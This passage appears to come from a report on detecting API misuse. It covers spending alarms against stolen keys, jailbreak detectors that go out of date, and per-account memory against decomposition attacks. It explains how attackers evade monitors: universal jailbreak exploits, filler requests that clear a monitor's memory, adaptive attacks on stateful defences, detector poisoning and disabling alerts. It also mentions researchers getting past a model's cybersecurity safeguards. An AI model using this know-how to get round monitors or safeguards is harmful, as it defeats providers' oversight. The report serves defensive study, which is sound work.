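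CUSUM is closely related to the log-likelihood ratios used to combine detectors. Maghsoodloo (2013) derives one from the other in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*. Suppose daily usage follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and abuse raises the average from *m* to *m* + δ. The log-likelihood ratio for one day is then δ(*x* − *m* − δ/2)/σ², which is positive when the day's usage is closer to the abusive average than to the normal one. With *k* = δ/2, CUSUM adds up these ratios, apart from the constant factor δ/σ². That factor is 0.1 in the example, so the alarm at $50 corresponds to a log-likelihood ratio of 5, meaning that the usage since the total was last zero is about 150 times as likely under abuse as under normal use.

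*Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, calls *k* = δ/2 optimal because, among all charts with the same rate of false alarms, it gives the shortest average wait to detect a rise of δ. The defender therefore has to decide in advance how large a rise to look for.

Statisticians call the average wait until an alarm the *average run length*. For the daily alarm, it is 1 divided by the chance that a single day exceeds $130, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains. The CUSUM figures come from tables published by the statistics software company SAS.

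| Average daily usage | Days until the daily alarm at $130 | Days until the CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (no abuse) | 741 | 931 |
| $102.50 | 336 | 142 |
| $105 | 161 | 38 |
| $110 | 44 | 10 |
| $120 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| $130 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| $150 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The CUSUM detects the rise to $110 in about 10 days, compared with 44 for the daily alarm, and raises fewer false alarms. JMP, another statistics package, gives the same 44 and 10 days. Its figures for the time between false alarms under normal usage are 370 days for the daily alarm and 465 for the CUSUM, because its alarms also respond to drops in usage, which doubles the rate of false alarms. The daily alarm detects very large jumps slightly faster, so it makes sense to run both, which the textbook chapter says is often done.

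At one false alarm per account every 931 days, a provider that ran this method on 1,000,000 accounts would get about 1,070 false alarms a day. A company with 500 users would get about one every two days, which one administrator could handle.

CUSUM also detects slow growth. If usage rises by $1 a day from $100, and we ignore random variation, the cumulative sum passes $50 on the 15th day, when usage has reached $115.

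### Choosing the normal level

CUSUM loses much of its advantage if *m* moves too. Suppose the defender resets *m* every day to the average of the previous 30 days, and usage jumps from $100 to $110. The first day adds $5 to the total, but *m* then rises by about 33 cents a day, so each day adds less than the one before. The total peaks at $40 after about 15 days and then falls back to zero. The alarm goes off only if random variation pushes the total over $50.

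Keeping *m* fixed has the opposite problem, because an honest customer with a growing business will set off the alarm repeatedly. One compromise is to calculate *m* from an older period, such as the 30 days that ended a month ago, which gives the CUSUM a month to detect abuse before it affects the baseline. Another is to update *m* only after someone has investigated an alarm and found an innocent explanation.

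The run lengths also hold only if the defender knows the true average and standard deviation, and each day's usage is independent of the last. Real usage often follows the working week. An office that spends $120 on weekdays and $50 on weekend days averages exactly $100, but the running total rises by $15 every weekday and passes $50 every Thursday. Comparing each day with the same day in earlier weeks would fix this, but building up enough history takes longer. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring language models as this kind of change detection, and suggests looking for changes in each value's distribution given the values before it.

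An account opened for abuse has no normal period, so the data used to define its baseline already includes the abuse. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same problem with CUSUM in a different setting, the gradual loss of quality in long conversations with a model. The decline began at the first turn, so the baseline data already included it. A CUSUM rule developed on one model and applied unchanged to two others detected only 6 of 18 and 1 of 18 declining conversations within 33 turns.

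Thieves can also create this situation inside an established customer's account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes a Google finding that one thief kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts within the victim's cloud account. Each service account is too new to have a useful baseline, so the defender has to track spending across the whole cloud account.

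### Adding up flags instead of dollars

The same formula can add up a classifier's flags while accounting for how many requests someone sends. With the earlier check, which flags 0.1% of innocent requests and 1% of abusive ones, an innocent business that sends 10,000 requests and an abuser who sends 1,000 both average 10 flags.

Let *t* count requests, and let *x* be 1 for a flagged request and 0 for any other. With *m* = 0.001, the likelihood ratios give a *k* of about 0.0029, so a flag adds 1 and every request subtracts *m* + *k*, or 0.0039. The abuser's ten flags add 10 and the 1,000 requests subtract about 4, leaving a total of around 6. The business's ten flags also add 10, but its 10,000 requests could subtract up to 39, so its total keeps returning to zero. This corrects for volume, but flags still cluster on honest security researchers.

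*SafeDream* (2026), a jailbreak detector, uses a CUSUM within one conversation. It converts each turn's risk score to log odds, subtracts the average for innocent conversations, and adds up the results. But it doesn't subtract an extra allowance *k*, so the total for a long innocent conversation would tend to climb by chance, and a threshold chosen on short conversations could raise too many false alarms on long ones.

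A CUSUM stores only a few numbers per account and no text. By contrast, the Alan Turing Institute warns that continuously analyzing usage patterns can require storing petabytes of request logs for a busy API.

### What volume can and cannot show

Stolen keys are the easiest case to detect. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a three-developer company in Mexico that usually spent $180 a month on Google's models. A thief ran up the $82,314 in 48 hours, which is a normal month's spending about every six minutes. Almost any alert would have detected this, and the company complained that Google had no basic guardrails against such extreme anomalies. Google Cloud lets customers set budget alerts, but these don't stop the spending.

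These thefts happen so fast that a daily total is nearly useless for catching them. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports a case from the security firm CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. To stop an attack this fast, a defender needs a check that runs every few seconds or a budget that blocks requests automatically. CUSUM is more useful against a thief who takes a little every day, though the thefts that make the news are rarely like that. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google's security team contrasting the theft of AI access with cryptojacking, the use of stolen computers to mine cryptocurrency, which drains resources gradually.

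Unit 42 warns that attackers who take over a privileged developer account can remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts and logging, so alerts should run somewhere that the account can't control. Request volume also won't reveal the theft itself. One group took keys from public code repositories and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts, according to Help Net Security.

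Volume is also useful for detecting bulk collection by rival developers, provided that the defender adds up usage across the right accounts. It does not help against someone who asks a few dangerous questions, since these may cost only cents.

Alerts on unusual usage also flag plenty of innocent activity. A product launch, or a batch job that summarizes an entire archive overnight, can look the same as theft on a graph of spending. Suppose one account in 10,000 has a stolen key, and in a given week usage doubles for 90% of those accounts and 1% of the others. Only about 0.9% of the accounts whose usage doubled would have a stolen key.

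### Adding other signals

A switch to a more expensive model may be another sign of abuse. TechRadar quotes Google describing a thief who signed victims up for pay-as-you-go access and selected premium models. Cloudflare's dashboard shows each user's most-used model, so an administrator can check for a switch.

Suppose half of the stolen keys switch to a more expensive model in the week of the theft, compared with 5% of honest accounts. If switching models were independent of doubled usage, seeing both would raise the probability of theft from 0.9% to about 8%. But a product launch can bring both more usage and a new model. If half of the honest accounts whose usage doubled also switched, the probability would stay at 0.9%. The published cases show that thieves sometimes switch models but not how often honest customers do, so we don't know which calculation is more realistic.

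Repeated prompts have a similar problem. They are good evidence of automation, but a legitimate batch job may also send the same instructions a million times with different documents. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes detecting model copying from request volume, bursts and the diversity of the model's replies. It measures diversity with Self-BLEU, a score for how much the texts in a set overlap, but doesn't measure how well this detection works.

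The timing of requests probably helps most with automated accounts. Lu and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarizes support tickets every three hours. A request at an odd time would be suspicious for that agent but not for an engineer with irregular hours. They don't measure how much timing improves detection, and their alert conditions use only cost. They are also working on a classifier that sorts requests into categories such as coding and writing, so that an administrator can see when a user's extra spending goes on something new.

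Where the requests come from may depend less on volume than any of these signals does. A legitimate launch often runs on the company's usual servers, while a resale service sends requests from its own. Unit 42 has published 12 IP addresses used for malicious API calls and the name of the client software. It also recommends network boundaries that stop stolen keys from working outside the company's infrastructure, which would prevent this kind of resale without waiting for an alert.

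## Jailbreak detectors that go out of date: ten months of timestamped conversations

Spending baselines go out of date when customers change how they work, and classifiers go out of date because people keep finding new wordings to get past them. Researchers have mostly measured the effect on classifiers using jailbreaks.

A *jailbreak* is a text written to make a model drop its refusals. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical one into an *exploit*, which is the trick, often a long role-play, and a *payload*, which is the forbidden question. The exploit in a universal jailbreak works with almost any payload, so anyone can copy it and add their own question.

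Copying is common because good jailbreaks are hard to write. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past an early version of its classifiers on the first of eight forbidden questions. Only four got through all eight, and they needed an average of about 50 hours each. *Do Anything Now* (2023) sorted jailbreaks found online into 131 groups of similar texts, and about 91% of the groups had fewer than nine members. The paper suggests that people share and adapt the effective jailbreaks across platforms, while the rest soon vanish. Reuse helps the defender, since a detector that learns one popular jailbreak can stop everyone who copies it.

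### Building ten months of traffic

Providers rarely release their traffic, so Piet and colleagues built a substitute dataset covering February to December 2023, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests. The benign requests come from WildChat, a collection of real chats with a public chatbot service.

Most of the jailbreaks come from websites rather than logged chats. About 3,000 come from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a site where people posted universal jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, the team drew ten at random, favoring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, and gave each one a different harmful payload. Another 900 come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the team confirmed these by hand. The dataset therefore simulates how jailbreaks spread, using real exploits and dates.

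The labels on the benign requests are a bit less reliable. The team had Mistral, a small open model, answer every WildChat request, ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the replies, and read only the 1,200 requests whose replies the tool flagged. They found 54 more jailbreaks this way, but any that failed against Mistral are probably still labeled benign.

As usual in misuse benchmarks, abuse is far more common here than in live traffic: about one request in six is a jailbreak.

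### How much accuracy a fixed detector loses

The researchers trained a detector, based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, on the first month of conversations and did not update it afterward. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

This is probably close to the mildest case, because the team assumed that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it. The decay therefore comes only from changes in which jailbreaks are popular. Innocent traffic changes as well. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests failed on the much longer ones that occur in production.

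### Retraining on the detector's own verdicts

The obvious remedy is to have people label new requests every week, but that is expensive. Piet and colleagues tried *self-training* instead:

1. People label the first month of requests, and the team trains a detector on them.
2. For the next week, the detector gives a verdict on every new request.
3. Those verdicts become the labels, and the team trains a new detector on all the data so far.
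4. The new detector handles the following week, and the cycle repeats.

This can work because a new jailbreak usually resembles earlier ones, so the current detector still catches most copies of it. Training on those copies makes the next detector more confident about the new wording.

With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of innocent requests, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks and the self-trained one caught 99.7%. A detector retrained with correct labels for every request also caught 99.7%, so human labels after the first month made no measurable difference. The false positive rate is based on fewer than 20 wrongly flagged requests, so it is imprecise.

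Weekly retraining isn't always necessary. On the last month of data, detectors retrained weekly and monthly both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks. Weekly retraining mattered more when people had labelled only the first week of data. In that case, the detector never got its false positive rate down to 0.1%. At a rate of 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 95.6% with monthly retraining, and 95.5% with retraining every two months or no retraining at all.

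### Recognizing a jailbreak by its effect

Self-training depends on new jailbreaks looking somewhat like old ones. The second remedy, *active monitoring*, looks at what a suspected jailbreak does to a model when combined with many different questions. It needs no training and works in three steps:

1. The moderation tool checks the model's reply. If the reply is harmless, the process stops there.
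2. A language model splits the request into exploit and payload, which it does correctly about 95% of the time.
3. The monitor combines the exploit with ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to Mistral. If the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor flags the exploit.

As in the cascades at Anthropic and Google, the check that takes little compute runs first. Counting kinds of harm instead of harmful replies helps exclude texts written for one purpose. For example, a violent story prompt may produce ten violent replies whatever question the monitor inserts, but those replies count as only one kind of harm.

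This table gives error rates per request, with the share of successful jailbreaks in brackets where the team reported it. A jailbreak counts as successful if it drew a harmful reply.

| Detector | Innocent requests flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| Self-trained weekly | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Trained once | 1% | 2.0% |
| Self-trained weekly | 1% | 0.2% |
| Active monitoring alone | 1% | 18.5% (4.1%) |
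| Self-trained weekly, plus active monitoring | 1.1% | 0.1% (0.03%) |

The last row uses the "either fires" rule. If the two detectors' false alarms were independent, the combined false positive rate would be about 2%, so the actual rate of 1.1% suggests that they mostly flag the same innocent requests. The combination is still a poor way to block requests automatically. If one request in 10,000 is a jailbreak, a million requests contain 100 jailbreaks. Over those million requests, the combination would catch about 0.1 more jailbreaks than the self-trained detector and flag about 1,000 more innocent requests.

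Active monitoring is more useful for finding jailbreaks that the detector has never seen. Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of machine-generated attack that were not in the dataset. Among the attacks that drew harmful replies, the self-trained detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, while active monitoring caught 51% and 79%. The researchers suggest using active monitoring to flag new jailbreaks for human analysts, who can add examples to the detector's training data.

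Active monitoring has more than one chance to detect a jailbreak that is reused. Including failed attacks, it flagged 40% of the harder kind. If each use had an independent 40% chance of detection, ten uses would reveal the jailbreak 99% of the time. But the misses came mostly from step 2 failing on nonsensical text, and step 2 would probably fail on the next copy of the same jailbreak too.

### When the detector's labels are wrong

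Suppose two new jailbreaks appear in the same week, with 100 copies of each. The detector flags 90 copies of the first and 10 of the second. In the next training set, 90 copies of the first jailbreak are labeled correctly, but 90 copies of the second are labeled "innocent". The new detector will probably do better on the first jailbreak and worse on the second.

Malware detection researchers call this *self-poisoning*. *ADAPT* (2025) describes it as errors that reinforce themselves as the data changes, and *LFreeDA* (2025) warns that they spread rapidly when the change is severe. Piet and colleagues didn't retrain their detector on the machine-generated attacks, but its recall on them was 10% and 14%, so self-training would presumably have trained it to classify them as harmless.

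Other experiments show the effect of bad labels more directly. At a 1% false positive rate, a model about a third the size of the main detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks when retrained on correct labels but only 94.6% when retrained on its own labels. It could learn the new jailbreaks but couldn't label them accurately enough. To save compute, the team also retrained the main detector on only the half of the data it was least sure about. Recall fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the recall of a detector that was never retrained, perhaps because the requests a detector is unsure about are the most likely to be mislabeled.

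An attacker who knows that a detector learns from its own verdicts could try to corrupt its training data, slowly enough that no single week looks odd. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that corrupting 1% of a detector's training data can be enough to reverse nearly all its verdicts on chosen kinds of request. The damage would reach every customer, because they all get the same detector. A provider can limit how many training examples come from any one account, though this only helps if the attacker can't easily open more accounts. It can also test each new version on a fixed set of human-labelled requests before using it.

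### Retraining on live traffic in 2026

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a detector that screens requests to its customers' AI systems. Its retraining system relies on people to confirm new threats instead of trusting the detector's verdicts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) reports that the company had to adapt the detector to 15 new threats between April and June 2026. The retraining system handled 14 of them, taking 16 to 24 hours each, including about two hours of staff time. The same work by hand used to take 40 to 90 hours. Staff took over the remaining threat, which used a language with little training data.

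Some threats were new jailbreaks, and others were new kinds of harmful request in ordinary wording. To find the second type, the system turns each conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It picks out conversations that lie far from anything in the training data, groups similar ones, and alerts staff when a group reaches 30. Once staff confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples based on it. The system then trains a new detector on these and the earlier data. It doesn't deploy the new version if accuracy on any earlier threat has dropped too far.

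The table compares the original detector with the version trained for each of two threats. Rates are per conversation, which here means a single request or exchange.

| Threat | Version | Recall | Innocent conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | Original | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Help with gambling | Retrained | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | Original | 97.4% | 66.9% |
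| Role-play jailbreaks | Retrained | 97.7% | 1.7% |

An outdated detector can flag too many conversations as well as too few. The original detector caught nearly all the role-play jailbreaks in that test, but it also flagged two-thirds of the innocent conversations. Ming and colleagues chose threats that the detector handled badly, so these figures don't show how fast its accuracy fell on general traffic.

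They also tested *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a detector that updates itself when requests look different from earlier traffic. It never adapted to two of the new kinds of harm, because their wording was not unusual. Sangfor keeps the human confirmation partly because it makes the system harder to poison.

Retraining a detector against one jailbreak can make it worse for honest customers. Within days of Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier, ready within three weeks, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

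### Noticing that a detector is out of date

A provider could watch the detector's scores across all traffic and investigate when they shift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample from normal traffic. The method detected 87% of artificial shifts, and with the 100-score window it took about 40 requests on average. However, the test streams switched abruptly from harmless requests to mostly harmful ones, which is much easier to detect than gradual drift. False alarms also rose 5.4-fold on more varied traffic when the monitor wasn't recalibrated on it. A new jailbreak that the detector scores as harmless would barely change the scores, so this method may miss the failures that matter most.

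*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a stream of attacks comes from a method the defender already knows. The detector measures how poorly the last ten requests fit each known method and raises an alarm when even the best fit stays poor for three requests in a row. It detected 46% of new attack methods. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, much like a CUSUM, detected 65%, but evidence from before a change of method can still affect its result. Adding either version to an existing detector raised the share of successful jailbreaks caught by 7 to 10 percentage points. The test assumes that every request in the stream is an attack and that attackers switch methods only occasionally. Live traffic mixes requests from many people, so the defender would first have to separate them.

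### A change in one account or in all traffic

Spending alerts look for a change in one customer's behavior, but jailbreaks can change without a trend in any one account. If 10,000 people each try a new jailbreak once, it appears 10,000 times in the traffic but only once per account. A trend in one account is a reason to look at that customer, while a trend across all traffic may mean that the detector needs retraining.

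Retraining can also make an honest account look as if it has changed. The earlier CUSUM on a classifier's flags added 1 for each flag and subtracted 0.0039 for each request. If a retrained classifier flags 0.5% of a programmer's harmless requests instead of 0.1%, the programmer's total rises by about 1.1 for every 1,000 requests and eventually sets off the alarm, even though the programmer's work hasn't changed.

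The provider could fix this by comparing each account's flag rate with that of similar accounts in the same week. But this comparison would miss a wave of abuse that raised the flag rate for all of them, so the provider would need a separate check on the traffic as a whole.

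## Remembering what one account has asked: from image classifiers to language models

Even a freshly retrained classifier misses a decomposition attack if it judges one request at a time. The defender has to keep some record of each customer's past requests and judge them together. Researchers first tried this on image classifiers, a few years before chatbots became popular.

### Counting near-identical images

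An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog". An *adversarial example* is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that makes the classifier return the wrong label. Someone who can only send in pictures and read the labels usually has to find such changes by trial and error, sending thousands of slightly different versions of one picture.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting the series of queries an attacker sends while searching for an adversarial image, instead of detecting the final image. Their monitor computes an embedding of each image and stores it under the customer's account. When a new image arrives, the monitor finds the 50 most similar images that the account has already sent and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold,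 the provider bans the account. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of requests in a random stream of ordinary images would trigger it.

The monitor flagged standard attacks about as often as it could, which is once every 51 pictures, because it needs 50 earlier pictures before it can flag the next one and clears its record after each flag. One attack sent 14,720 pictures on average and set off 288 flags. If the attacker loses an account with each flag, producing a single altered image takes 288 accounts. The most effective disguise the team tried still required 97 accounts. Keeping the records is cheap, at about 14 cents a month for an account that sends 1,800 pictures a minute and has 100 hours of history on file.

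However, the 0.1% comes from a stream of unrelated pictures. A customer who classifies security camera frames sends nearly identical pictures all day and would probably trigger the monitor constantly.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested four defences of this kind, including the 2019 one, against attacks adapted to them. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. The defences failed partly because every rejection or ban gives the attacker information about which requests the monitor treats as similar. Chen and colleagues had suggested delaying bans to reduce this leak, but the provider then answers more of the attacker's requests.

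*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that the adapted attack succeeds against the paper's new defence only by adding so much noise to the picture that the attack is pointless. But that result comes from the defence's own designers, and some of the defences that Feng and colleagues broke had also looked perfect in their designers' tests.

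Similarity between requests is a much weaker signal of abuse for language models than for image classifiers. The pieces of a split-up task can be very different from each other, and legitimate batch jobs also send similar requests. A monitor for text therefore has to look for suspicious requests and for combinations that are more suspicious than the individual requests in them.

### Memory within one conversation

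The simplest kind of memory covers a single conversation. Each new message arrives with the earlier ones, so the provider only needs a rule for combining the messages' scores.

Averaging is a poor rule, as Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, explains. If every message in a conversation scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, the average stays at 0.5 however long the conversation gets. Corll built a firewall that sits between an app and the model and scans each user message for phrases typical of jailbreaks, such as claims that an administrator has approved the request. It doesn't call a language model, which would add 100 to 500 milliseconds per request. It combines the messages like this:

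Score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages with a match + 0.15 × (number of different kinds of match − 1)

The firewall also adds bonuses for scores that keep rising and for repeated attempts at nearly the same message. It blocks the request if the total reaches 0.7.

| Scores of four messages | Average, weighted towards later messages | Corll's score | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.41 | No |
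| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 (two kinds of match) | 0.23 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Yes |

This improves on the average, but its second term depends on the share of messages that match, not on a running total as in CUSUM, so 20 matching messages out of 20 score no higher than four out of four. Harmless messages also lower the score. Four messages that score 0.5 among 36 harmless ones give only 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.545, and the firewall lets them through.

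On 588 attack conversations and 10,066 innocent ones, the firewall had 90.8% recall and a false positive rate of 1.2% per conversation. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, its precision would be under 1%. The innocent conversations were mostly real chats, but Corll assembled nearly all of the attacks from phrases in a collection of jailbreaks, which made them more uniform than real attacks would be. When Corll raised the weight on the share of matching messages from 0.375 to 0.4, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a large group of the artificial attacks had the same score and crossed the threshold together.

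Corll also tried the firewall, which relies on phrase matching, on conversations that escalate gradually without any typical jailbreak phrases, and it caught none of them.

A trained network can use meaning as well as phrases. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) turns each message into an embedding and feeds the embeddings one by one to a recurrent neural network, which updates a fixed-length list of numbers at each step. This list summarizes the conversation so far, and a classifier reads it together with the latest message. The whole process takes less than 20 milliseconds. Rereading the whole conversation takes more computing as the conversation grows, and rereading only the last few messages misses attacks spread over more messages than that.

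On 210 jailbreak conversations and 800 innocent ones, DeepContext had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two open classifiers from Meta and IBM. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. If DeepContext's precision and recall were both 84%, for example, it would wrongly flag about 34 of the 800 innocent conversations, or 4%, which would be far too many for automatic blocking.

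The jailbreak conversations in this test were also longer, with a median of seven turns compared with four for the innocent ones. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, trained simple classifiers on the path that a conversation's embeddings follow, and found that the number of turns largely explained their near-perfect results. Many long conversations in live traffic are innocent, so a detector that relies on length would wrongly flag the users who have them.

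More context also seems to help for better reasons. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) measures how well a model's internal activations separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. The separation improved as attacks progressed and usually got worse without the conversation history. So detection works best late in an attack, when the model may already have given away most of what the attacker wanted. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks over several turns, recommends judging monitors on how early and how consistently they intervene, as well as on whether their final verdict is correct.

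Labelling is also a problem. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a training set of 98,626 conversations, including some that split a harmful goal into harmless-looking questions. It labels a conversation as a jailbreak if any reply contains harmful content. Under that rule, a conversation counts as safe if each reply is harmless alone, even if the replies are dangerous together.

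### How recognizable the pieces are

An attacker can evade a detector that tracks only one conversation by starting another. In the study that described the Las Vegas case, Brown and colleagues tested whether a provider could do better by remembering everything a user asks.

The researchers first needed questions that were both dangerous and hard. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, into more harmful ones. They kept only those that safety-trained models refused, that weak models got wrong, and that several strong models without such refusals answered the same way. About 1% of the candidates met all three criteria, leaving 50 multiple-choice biology questions. GPT-5 refused nearly all of these when asked directly. When the researchers split them into smaller questions, GPT-5's answers helped a weak model get about half of the original questions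 right, compared with about a quarter for random guessing.

The team then measured how well a classifier could distinguish pieces of the refused questions ("unsafe") from pieces of ordinary WMDP questions ("safe"). The leading models of the time almost always answered the ordinary questions.

The results use *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from very strict to very lax. This area equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unsafe request higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

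Llama Guard, Meta's open classifier for harmful text, had an AUC of 0.60 on the pieces, little better than chance, and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks of the same questions. After the team trained it on a fifth of the requests, its AUC rose to 0.89 for jailbreaks but only 0.76 for the pieces. This training favored the defender, who would not normally have examples of the exact attack in advance.

AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on the base rate or the choice of threshold. But it weights all false positive rates equally, and a provider only cares about very low ones. If the scores of safe and unsafe requests follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a recall of only about 9% at a false positive rate of 1%.

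### The latest requests or the most suspicious ones

The team compared two kinds of memory, both limited in size because the model that judges the user can read only so much text at once.

- A *rolling window* holds the user's most recent requests. Each new request pushes out the oldest one, so an attacker can clear the memory by sending harmless filler.
- A *suspicion buffer* holds the requests with the highest harmfulness scores out of everything the user has ever sent, up to 30. The trained Llama Guard scores each request. A language model then reads the list, from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the provider refuses further requests.

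The idea of clearing a monitor's memory with filler requests is older than language models. Chen and colleagues calculated that doing so would raise the cost of one altered image from about $20 to about $1,500 if the monitor kept the last 10,000 images. But the judge in Brown and colleagues' test can read only about 30 requests, so clearing its memory costs almost nothing.

If an account sends 400 requests, 20 of them harmful and spread at random, a rolling window of 30 requests contains 1.5 harmful ones on average and has a 20% chance of containing none. If the attacker instead sends all the harmful requests first, the window contains none of them once 30 harmless requests have followed.

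The suspicion buffer does better, but how much better depends on the classifier that fills it. The table shows the average number of harmful requests in a memory of 30, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Memory | Account with 400 requests | Account with 4,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Last 30 requests | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 30 most suspicious, scored with an AUC of 0.60 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 30 most suspicious, scored with an AUC of 0.76 | 6 | 1.5 |
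| 30 most suspicious, scored perfectly | 20 | 20 |

Filler affects the buffer only because a realistic classifier gives some of it high scores by chance, and more filler means more of these errors. In the 400-request account, the trained classifier fills 24 of the buffer's 30 places with harmless requests. This is still a large improvement, since harmful requests make up 20% of the buffer but only 5% of the account's traffic.

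Innocent accounts also have a buffer of 30 requests that look suspicious. Under the same assumptions, if an account has made 400 harmless requests, each of the 30 in its buffer has a higher score than the typical harmful request. Adding up the scores would therefore be a poor way to judge the user, so the judge has to read the requests and decide whether they fit together. The problem gets worse as an account ages, because the most suspicious 30 requests out of 40,000 look worse than the most suspicious 30 out of 400. A provider could delete requests after some months, but a patient attacker could wait until they were deleted.

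The buffer takes fairly little compute because its contents rarely change. If scores have no trend over time, the 400th request has a 30 in 400 chance of getting into the buffer. The contents change about 107 times over 400 requests and about 176 times over 4,000, while a rolling window changes with every request. The compute-heavy judge only has to run when the buffer changes, so the design is in effect a cascade.

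### What the memory gained

The researchers simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier requests. They gave the suspicion buffer to two judges, the trained Llama Guard (8 billion parameters) and Llama 3 70B, a general model about nine times as large. The last column of the table is converted from AUC, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Judge | What it judges | AUC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
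|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama Guard | One request | 0.76 | 9% |
| Trained Llama Guard with the buffer | One user | 0.79 | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | One request (presumably) | 0.71 | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B with the buffer | One user | 0.86 | 21% |

The small model barely benefited. The large one was worse at judging without the buffer but much better with it, which fits the idea that the difficult part is seeing how the requests relate. Newer models are much better at reading long lists than Llama 3 70B, so repeating the test today would probably show a larger gain. The two figures for each model aren't quite comparable, however, because one counts requests and the other counts users.

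Brown and colleagues also measured precision as the attacker adds filler, with the threshold set for 90% recall:

| Harmful share of an attacker's requests | Precision, judging requests separately | Precision, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

When one request in 100 is harmful, judging requests separately gives a precision of 1.5%, barely better than the 1% from flagging everything. With the buffer, precision hardly depends on the amount of filler, but at least four out of five flagged users are innocent in every row. The researchers also say that filler can significantly increase false alarms for all the detectors they tried.

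The last rows of the buffer column are hard to believe. If users have at most 400 requests and one in 4,000 of an attacker's requests is harmful, attackers have sent at most 0.1 harmful requests on average. Most have sent none, so no memory could find them. Either this table uses much longer histories than the main test, or the 17.4% is close to what the monitor would get by flagging users at random. The paper doesn't give the proportion of harmful users, which would show which explanation is right.

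### How far the test resembles real use

The researchers drew each simulated attacker's harmful requests at random from a pool of pieces, so the requests in a buffer may come from several unrelated questions. Someone working towards one goal would send more closely related requests, which should be easier for the judge to recognize. In that respect, the test may be too hard.

The innocent users are unusual too, because all of their requests are pieces of questions about hazardous knowledge. They resemble biology researchers more than typical customers, whose requests are mostly about things like code and homework. A monitor would rarely confuse those requests with weapons research, so the false positive rate across all customers would probably be much lower than in the test. The test may still be a decent guide to how the monitor would treat legitimate biologists.

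Each request is labeled by its source. A piece of a refused question counts as unsafe even if it's a textbook question, while a very similar piece of a WMDP question counts as safe. No classifier could separate such a pair, so the labels limit how well any detector can do on single requests. However, GPT-4.1 wrote the refused questions and WMDP's authors wrote the others, so a classifier trained on both sets could learn to recognize writing style instead of danger. That advantage would disappear in real use.

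Fifty questions is also a small number, and they all concern one subject. Another 15 questions covered cybersecurity, but models refused these much less often, so splitting them up helped the attacker less.

### Reading the whole history

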